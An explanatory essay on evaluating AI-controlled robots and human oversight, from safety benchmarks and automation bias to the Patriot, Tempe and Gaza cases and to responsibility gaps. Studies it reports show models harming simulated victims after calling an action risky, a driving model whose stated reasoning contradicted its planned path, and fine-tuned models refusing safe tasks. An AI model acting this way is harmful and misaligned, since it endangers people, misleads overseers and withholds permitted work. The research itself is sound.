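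Google has since extended the benchmark twice. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents ASIMOV-2.0, which tests common-sense knowledge of physical safety, for instance that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists the additions as computer-generated videos, tasks with physical constraints, and better coverage of rare injuries.

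The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 and puts the reasoning model in charge of an action model. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, also report that the planner stopped a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

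These tests are closer to a robot's real work than a questionnaire is, but Google both built the model and wrote the tests. Its terms of use are also more cautious than its safety claims. In the model card, Google tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport, or anywhere else a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, so a firm could not treat the test scores as permission to put the model in a care robot.

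### Moral choices in words and in pictures

A model that makes sensible moral choices in text may choose differently when it is shown the same situation in an image. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Simulation to measure this difference. The simulation generates dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice some people to save others, and draws each as a scene in the style of a sandbox video game.

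The software can change one feature of a dilemma while holding the others constant. Three of these features concern the act itself:

- **Personal force:** whether the decision-maker harms someone directly or through some intermediary.
- **Intention of harm:** whether the harm is the means of saving others or only a side effect.
- **Self-benefit:** whether the decision-maker gains by acting.

Each feature has two settings, so every dilemma has 2³ = 8 versions. Other variables describe the characters, including their age, race, profession and whether they are human. One part of the study varied only the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed, in seven steps from 1:10 to 10:1. The full set has 84,240 samples.

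Yang and colleagues gave six models the dilemmas in three forms. In text form, the model read a short description. In image form, it received a picture with the description written on it. In caption form, it first described the picture and copied out the writing, then decided from those notes. The notes contain much the same detail as the picture, so a difference between a model's decisions in the caption and image forms is probably due to vision rather than extra information.

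When given text, most models were more likely to act if acting saved more lives. LLaMA-3.2-90B acted with a probability of about 0.1 when acting would save one life and lose ten, and about 0.6 when it would save ten and lose one. When the model was given pictures, that probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted when given text but nearly always acted when given pictures, even if acting would save one life and lose ten.

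The features of the act also lost their usual effect. The table shows how much each feature changed the log odds of acting. A negative number means the feature made the model less likely to act.

| Feature and model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means, LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Gain for the decision-maker, LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

Some of the changes may not be for the worse. In text, the models tended to favour women over men and the poor over the rich. These preferences almost disappeared in images, which Yang and colleagues count as a loss of values, although many people would want a rescue robot to ignore a victim's wealth. Their trials with combinations of features are more worrying. When images replaced captions, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's decision-making explained by the characters' features rose from 58% to 95%, while the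 share explained by the number of lives fell from about 22% to under 5%.

The image form differs from a robot's normal situation because a robot usually receives its instruction as text and only the scene as a picture. The six models are no longer the newest, and some did less badly than others. Gemini-2.5-flash weighed numbers more consistently across the three forms, and the larger of two Qwen models was steadier than the smaller. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a current model has this fault, but can test for it by repeating the three-way comparison.

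### Whether the stated reasons cause the movement

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, for example that a cyclist is ahead and the car should slow down. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which makes the model drive better, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the movement. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, since writing the text might improve the path even if the path depends on something that isn't in the text.

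An engineer could test whether the model's written reasoning is faithful by overwriting part of it. Suppose the model has written "keep lane" and the engineer changes this to "turn right". If the reasoning is faithful, the planned path must now turn right. If the car stays in its lane, something other than the written decision is controlling it. Altering the rust reading of Hooker's household robot is the same kind of test.

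Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 samples. One had learned from annotated examples, and the other had also gone through reinforcement learning, which generally brought its paths closer to those of expert drivers. An annotator judged whether each of the models' explanations fitted the scene. The extra training often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

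Overwriting the text is impractical during training, so the researchers used consistency as a substitute. They checked five links:

- from the camera image to the description of the scene,
- from the description to the justification,
- from the justification to the chosen manoeuvre,
- from the manoeuvre to the planned path, and
- from the justification directly to the path.

If R is 1 for a consistent link and 0 for an inconsistent one, the score for the whole explanation is

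F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅,

so one broken link makes the score zero. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to spot broken links, and rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of its explanations had no broken link, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was about 4% larger.

The last experiment used 66 scenes into which an image editor had inserted hazards such as a fire in the road or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio-trained model planned a suitable path in 31.8% of them, and an Alpamayo model did so in 15.4%. The explanation and the path were both appropriate, and matched each other, in only 7.6% of scenes for the Pinocchio-trained model and 4.6% for the Alpamayo model. That is about five scenes against three, too small a difference to show that one model is better. In one scene, a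 model wrote that it needed to slow down for the cyclist but planned to speed up.

Another AI model, Gemini, judged most of these results, and the driving models only planned paths without driving them. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect consistency score would not prove that the reasoning caused the path. A model could choose a path by some other process and write an explanation that matches. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 105 papers on language in robots and other embodied agents and found related gaps. Readable text does not show that its content fits the agent's surroundings or that the agent relies on it. Only 30 of the papers traced the steps from an observed outcome to a revision and then to a change in a later decision or attempt.

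### Judging people

A care robot also has to judge people's reactions, such as whether a patient has lost interest in a conversation. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0 on SHREC, a collection of real conversations between people and social robots. In one task, the model had to label part of a conversation as a social error by the robot, a display of social competence, or neither. In the other, it had to identify more specific social attributes, including how engaged the person was. Human annotators supplied the correct answers.

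| Model and input | Error or competence | Social attributes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, transcript | 26% | 41% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER, transcript | 29.6% | 38.2% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER, transcript and one image | 31.1% | 34.2% |

Weiner and Korpan suggest that training for robots may improve a model's judgements about what is evident in the conversation but worsen those about a person's inner state. They warn that the comparison cannot establish this, because the two models come from different families and any difference between them might have another cause. A general-purpose Gemini model would have been a better comparison, but the versions that SHREC's developers had tested were no longer available.

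The two models' scores are also too close to support a ranking. They differ by less than 4 percentage points on each task, and when Weiner and Korpan reran GPT-4o-mini on 25 samples to check their scoring, the result came within 6 points of the published one. Neither model did well, given that picking one of the three labels at random would be right a third of the time.

Errors about people matter more if they affect some groups more than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), a study by Hundt and colleagues, tested language models for direct discrimination in robot tasks such as choosing how close to stand to someone, choosing a facial expression, rescuing people and helping at home. It also assessed whether the models handled instructions safely in context. An earlier study had found that a robot algorithm identified pictures of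 Black people as "human" less often than pictures of other people. The 2024 paper calls for systematic and routine risk assessments because companies were already demonstrating robots run by language models among the public. A reviewer can start with pairs of requests that differ only in the person's described religion or disability, and check whether the robot stays farther from one person than the other.

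### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

A robot can answer a safety question correctly and still act dangerously. Chang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 91 simulated household scenes. In one, the instruction is "close the microwave" and a cat is in the door's path. GPT-6 Astra judged the action risky when asked, but when it controlled the robot, it planned to keep clear of the cat and then hit it with the door.

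The hazardous tasks cannot be completed safely, so the only right response is to refuse. Twelve vision-language models controlled the simulated arm through motion commands, and each received several wordings of every hazardous instruction. The simulator's records showed whether harm had occurred. In a separate test, the same models only had to say whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

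| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused | Failed at the task | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 |

GPT-6 Luna did better than Claude Fable 5.2 on the questions but caused more than twice as much harm, so a reviewer who had seen only the first column would have ranked them wrongly. Qwen3-VL, in the last row, caused very little harm, but only because it could hardly do any of the tasks. Chang and colleagues included 12 similar scenes with no hazard to distinguish cautious robots from incompetent ones.

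The eight vision-language-action models in the study almost never declined. One of them, π0.5, caused harm in 19.0% of episodes as released. Fine-tuning it on harmless demonstrations improved its task performance but raised its harm rate to 34.6%. Measuring only task success can miss harm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark in which tabletop robot models completed more than 90% of their tasks but acted unsafely in 18–28% of episodes, for example by knocking into something on the way.

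To find out why the agents caused harm, Chang and colleagues sorted 1,224 harmful episodes by the short notes the agents wrote after acting. In 48.7% of episodes, the agent mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard. In 26.2%, it mentioned one of them but gave no sign of recognizing a danger, as when an agent planned to set something down "just left of the baby". In 16.3%, the agent noted a danger and went ahead anyway. Given the evidence on faithfulness, these notes are weak evidence of what produced the movements, but a change to the written instructions also suggests that agents often caused harm because they failed to recognize the danger. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

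The simulator does not simulate heat, fire or breakage, so "harm" means a dangerous arrangement of objects, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner. Nobody has yet run these scenes on a real robot.

### Context that no rule list could cover

Defenders of these models can reply that they handle context no list of rules could cover. GPT-6 Astra can identify the danger without anyone having written a rule about cats and microwave doors. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes the common-sense constraints on a robot among people as innumerable. Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, which is an advantage over hand-written rules, at least for recognising hazards.

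The reply is weaker when the models have to act. They are supposed to be good at using context, but they did worst when they had to get it from the scene. They caused harm in 49.7% of episodes where only the image revealed the danger, compared with 25.2% where the original instruction stated it.

Designers can put fixed limits on speed and force underneath the model, which might have prevented the harm to the cat. These limits would not help with poisoning, the most harmful category in the tests, where the agents caused harm in 61.1% of episodes, because a robot can stay within them while placing a medicine bottle within a baby's reach.

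Robots also need responses other than refusal. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, proceed under safety constraints, recover from a failure, or call a human. It tested models on 1,632 tasks based on images from generated videos, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the risk and proposed a workable action. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met all three criteria in 56.1% of tasks with a single image and 61.5% of those with a sequence. On single images it chose the right response 72.6% of the time, so in some tasks it chose correctly but failed to identify the risk or propose a workable action. It also held back in 49.2% of the single-image tasks where it should have gone ahead. The models only gave written answers, which no robot carried out.

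Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on safety examples, which raised its score on sequences from 7.6% to 24.6%. But it now failed to proceed in 71.9% of the sequences where proceeding was safe, up from 10.5%, and it more often called for a human when it could have recovered by itself.

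## Assigning a human supervisor

Some robots alert a human supervisor when they are uncertain, and the supervisor must be able to give a useful answer in time. Other machines send no alerts, so a supervisor has to watch them and notice when something is going wrong. In both cases, a reviewer can check whether a competent person could do the job.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

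### What the supervisor needs

Asaro argued in 2012 that anyone who approves lethal force needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the decision. Gaube and colleagues add that supervisors can intervene only if they know when they need to act and have the power to do so.

These conditions also apply to civilian machines. Suppose a nurse in a control room supervises care robots in several homes. One robot has classified a patient as confused and is about to block his front door. The nurse needs

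- enough time to look and decide before the man reaches the door,
- information the robot may lack, such as whether he usually goes out alone,
- an understanding of how the robot detects confusion and when it gets this wrong,
- the authority to overrule it without asking a manager, and
- an intervention that works.

The last item is easy to overlook. A stop command is of little use if it arrives after the robot has moved, and it could hurt the man if he is leaning on the robot at the time.

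### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

A supervisor can approve each action, watch the machine and veto actions, or set limits before it starts. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. A machine that needs approval does not act, while one subject only to a veto or preset limits goes ahead.

| Arrangement | If the supervisor does nothing | What the job demands | How it tends to fail |
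|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The machine waits | A fresh judgement every time | Approval becomes a habit, or the delay causes harm |
| Watching with a veto | The machine acts | Constant attention and a fast reaction | The supervisor notices too late |
| Setting limits in advance | The machine acts within the limits | Foreseeing what could happen | Something happens that the limits do not cover |

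Requiring a supervisor's approval works for actions that are infrequent and can wait, such as a robot handing over a strong painkiller, but not for a self-driving taxi's braking. Giving the supervisor a veto instead allows the machine to act quickly, but this is useful only if the supervisor can recognise a mistake before its effects become irreversible.

Setting limits in advance lets people think them through properly. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would prepare by watching the weapon in simulation, slowed down if it normally acts too fast for people to follow, or sped up if it spends weeks crossing an ocean. Devitt doesn't specify what a directive should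 permit.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for software agents, such as one that handles a manager's email. If she reviews every step, she loses the benefit of delegating, but if she checks only overall patterns, she may find out about harm after it has happened. The paper recommends that she set rules, values and conditions under which the agent should consult her, then inspect its records and revise the rules. Firlej and Taeihagh report that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons includes one such condition, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should ask for further input or stop.

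A robot's owner may not be able to refine its rules by trial and error, because the first mistake could kill someone. Limits on where and how a robot operates can also fail to rule out dangerous situations. Uber let its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles an hour, and not on highways or in heavy rain. One of the cars was within all these limits when it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

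### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers in human-robot interaction use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many similar robots one person can operate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a version that Olsen and Goodrich published in 2003:

robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can operate 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. If each interaction requires a moral judgement that takes 60 seconds, the number falls to 60/60 + 1 = 2.

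Five robots is the most that one operator can supervise here. Each robot needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75-second cycle, so five keep her busy all the time, and she can't take a break or spend longer on a difficult case. If all five need attention at once, the last one waits a minute.

Measured values vary with the task. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier studies in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

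*FleetScape* (2026) used pilot studies to choose fleet sizes for an experiment with inspection drones. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Relaunching it after charging took about 5 seconds, taking manual control 38 seconds and replanning its route 51 seconds. About half of the interactions were take-offs, so these figures imply a fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) of roughly 9 to 12. If every interaction had taken a minute, the fan-out would have been about four.

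An operator's average workload also doesn't show what happens when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated, from tests of a single robot, that ten robots handling test tubes would occupy one operator for 30.8% of the time. It warns that this figure doesn't limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long robots might wait. If the robots needed help independently, two or more would need it at the same time about 4% of the time. But a power cut or a bad software update could cause all ten to need help at once.

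An operator can control more robots at once by giving one command to a whole group. This works for a command like "return to base", but it is much riskier for a moral judgement, because the facts that justify one robot's action may not hold where the next robot is.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even supervisors who have time to check a machine's output properly may accept it without doing so, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice that they should trust.

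*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

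On the easier pictures, where people could find the right answer by looking carefully, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected it in about 45% of the trials analysed, although some people may have done so because they were confident in their first answer.

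West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the comparison cannot show that this teaching caused the difference. Cadets may differ from other young people in many ways, and the public took the survey three years earlier. The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act because a machine has given no warning.

The public sample came from a larger experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that a little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. People with the least AI background had a 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Confidence also mattered, as people who got every practice picture right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared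 with over 25% for those who got none right. The advice was sometimes correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when software narrows a supervisor's choices. In the experiment, 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those available. The software left six, four, two or one of the actions available, and in the first nine situations it never removed the correct one.

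People with a single action available chose faster and more accurately than everyone else, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, but were no more accurate. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think people rarely did so because rejection was a "pseudo-choice" that could not have saved the drone.

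In the single-action group, the software did nearly all the useful work and the human added little except a delay, though an employer could still identify a person who had pressed the button.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise it to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

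The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures that combined. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's signal automatically, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a full picture of the airspace.

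The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. They had the authority to hold fire, and if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have made the computer reclassify it. But they lacked information and a good understanding of when the computer made mistakes.

After this accident, commanders tried to add a human check before firing. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired an interceptor, which hit the F-18.

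Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. After the shootdowns, a general asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very bad at this kind of work. They cannot stay alert for long when nothing happens, and once they have stopped controlling a system directly, they are slower to notice a problem and take over. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

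Hawley's laboratory also blamed the design process. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the laboratory's investigators found the Patriot's developers had automated functions without considering the effects on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks remained.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver sat at the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

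| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The driver looks up at the road |
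| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the woman's earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The company relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies.

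The alert sounded when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman, too late for anyone to act on it. The driver therefore had to notice the danger unaided, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road, and it named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause.

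The NTSB also found that Uber had made this failure more likely. The company had not recognised how easily drivers become complacent when automation usually works, and it supervised them poorly. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber told the driver to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake, ready to take over. The car was driving itself along the same route for the second time that night. Drivers can stay ready like this for a few minutes, but a safety plan that relies on them doing so for a whole shift is unrealistic.

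### Target approvals in Gaza

Journalists and human rights investigators have reported that, during the war in Gaza, Israeli officers approved targets suggested by AI after very short checks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers spent as little as twenty seconds on some approvals, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic of the target. According to these reports, the officers did not examine or understand why the system had chosen that person.

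Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this account. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they say early claims that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of the Lavender system reflected the level of confidence in a target that its commanders had chosen to accept.

The disagreement affects where a reviewer should look. If the early reports are right, the individual approvals were too quick to be real judgements about distinction or proportionality. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made an important moral decision earlier, when they decided how often the system could be wrong. Both could be true. An officer who spends twenty seconds on a file can check a person's sex, but cannot work out whether that person is a fighter or who else is in the building.

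### Training, design and human error

Training can help, as the cadets' results suggest. After 2003 the Army accepted that the Patriot could be wrong and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a more recent misidentification, in December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter jet after mistaking it for a missile.

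Designers can also change the interface. According to Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs encourage people to check the machine's output against independent evidence. For example, the nurse in the control room could view the patient's movements and give her opinion before she sees the robot's output. This takes time, so she can supervise fewer robots. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends keeping designs consistent across upgrades and notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

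Making a machine more accurate can make its supervisor less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Fewer errors may still get through overall. If a machine errs in 10% of cases and its supervisor catches half of the errors, 5% get through. If a better machine errs in 1% of cases and a less careful supervisor catches only a tenth of the errors, 0.9% get through. The maker of the second machine should not present its supervisor as much of a safeguard, because the improvement comes from the machine's accuracy.

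People also make terrible mistakes when they overrule machines. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Hawley criticizes the Patriot but accepts that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because people who tried to approve every shot would be overwhelmed.

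A reviewer should compare the supervised machine with realistic alternatives, including the machine alone and people alone. If the supervised machine does no better than either of these, the supervisor adds expense and may also become a convenient person to blame.

### Signs that supervision is nominal

A very high approval rate is a warning sign, but the reviewer needs to compare it with the machine's error rate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and its supervisors approve 995. Even if all five rejections were correct, the supervisors missed 45 of the 50 errors. If the system had made only five errors, the same approval rate could mean they caught every one.

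Review times can also show whether officers are reading the evidence. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 80 words in twenty seconds. If the evidence for a target fills three pages and most approvals take twenty seconds, the officers are not reading it. Anyone checking these times should look at the full range, since a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide many short ones.

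The best test of a supervisor is to insert some recommendations known to be wrong, in a simulator if the action could hurt someone, and count how many the supervisor stops. The test should take place late in an ordinary shift, with the usual number of machines. It should include dangers for which the machine gives no alert, because a supervisor may reliably reject bad suggestions and still miss a pedestrian the software overlooked.

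Other signs appear in how an organisation arranges the work. Approving may take one click while rejecting requires a written explanation. Managers may count delays but not missed errors. Supervisors may be unable to say what the machine measures, or to remember when they last overruled it.

Official approval does not guarantee that anyone has looked for these signs. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) followed a hypothetical targeting system through the Pentagon's process for buying software. The manager had to comply with policies on responsible AI, but the process had no fixed step for checking, before development went ahead, whether meaningful human oversight was technically possible.

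## Judging whether human control is meaningful

Even when a supervisor has enough time, good information and a working stop button, people may disagree about who should be held responsible if the machine hurts someone. Much of the demand for meaningful human control comes from the fear of a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but no one can fairly be held responsible.

### Harm that nobody can answer for

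*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. Everyone knows how a candle works, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user could expect that.

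A machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the terrain, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can argue that the learning method was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gained on Mars. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias thinks that in such cases, nobody may have had enough control to take the blame.

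Accidents that are nobody's fault are not new. Matthias would blame nobody if a technician lost a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm while driving it by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Society would bear the cost. The worry is that learning machines will make such cases much more common. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, so even a careful manufacturer could not prevent them all.

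The robot pet is a less convincing example than the Mars vehicle. Its maker may be unable to predict the gallop, but can predict that a robot free to change how it walks will sometimes move dangerously. The maker could also limit its speed. Matthias accepts that a maker might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings. So someone may be responsible for taking a risk even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident.

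Sparrow used the same problem to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) asks who would be responsible if such a weapon did something that people would normally call a war crime, and rules out the candidates one by one:

1. Nobody may kill in war unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for them, because they built the weapon to make its own choices.
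3. The commander cannot, because ordering the weapon into battle does not settle which choices it will make.
4. The weapon cannot, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. Therefore, nobody may use autonomous weapons in war.

*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's discussion of blaming the commander anyway. Sparrow accepts that an army could insist on this, but it would sometimes be holding officers entirely responsible for "actions over which they had no control".

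Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame or punishment. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain and justify to the victims what happened. In a public accountability gap, no official can give such an account to a court or parliament. In an active responsibility gap, nobody treats preventing the harm as their job. An insurer could pay the injured child's family without closing any of these gaps.

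### Commanders, operators and misplaced blame

Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists. Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues that they can be responsible because they are in command. For instance, an officer can prevent any harm the weapon might do by not deploying it.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's description of the weapon is incoherent, because in it the weapon makes real decisions but cannot be responsible for them. The paper holds that a weapon that really decides should bear the responsibility itself, and that otherwise the responsibility falls on the people who set it up. But "incoherent" seems too strong. A dog decides whom to bite, yet few people would hold the dog morally responsible, or its owner if he had taken every reasonable precaution.

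Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A general who had done so would have a strong motive to test the weapon properly. However, accepting responsibility would not give the general any more control over the weapon, so Sparrow could still object that blaming the general is unfair.

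People may also blame someone who never volunteered. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

The safety driver in the Tempe crash is a possible example of a moral crumple zone, though an imperfect one, because she could probably have acted in time if she had been watching the road. Blaming her alone would still hide Uber's share of the responsibility. A company worried about a responsibility gap may even create a moral crumple zone by seating someone next to the stop button so that there is always a person to blame.

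Himmelreich's reply shows that commanders have some control, but choosing whether to use a weapon is a crude form of it. An officer may be able to prevent every death by not launching the weapon, yet have no way to make it spare the wounded after launch. A theory of meaningful human control has to explain how much more control an officer needs.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why having a human in the loop, or having a human cause the outcome on purpose, is not enough for meaningful control. A human in the loop may be unable to influence the part of the process that matters most morally, or may lack the information and options to do more than press a button by reflex. A soldier who deliberately fires a weapon may badly misunderstand what it can do, or be in no state to respond properly. Some kinds of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm,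 but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

They take a better answer from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own everyday actions. On this theory, people do not need a mysterious power to escape all causes. They need guidance control, which has two conditions:

- **Responsiveness:** the process that leads to the action can recognise strong reasons for or against it, and can act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.
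- **Ownership:** the process is the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it.

A woman with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone in the street who needs help and know that she ought to go out, but be unable to. Her decision-making does not respond to the reason she recognises, so it fails the responsiveness condition. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons very well, but they are his brainwasher's reasons, so he fails the ownership condition. A man who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because he chose to rely on the coin and knew it was random.

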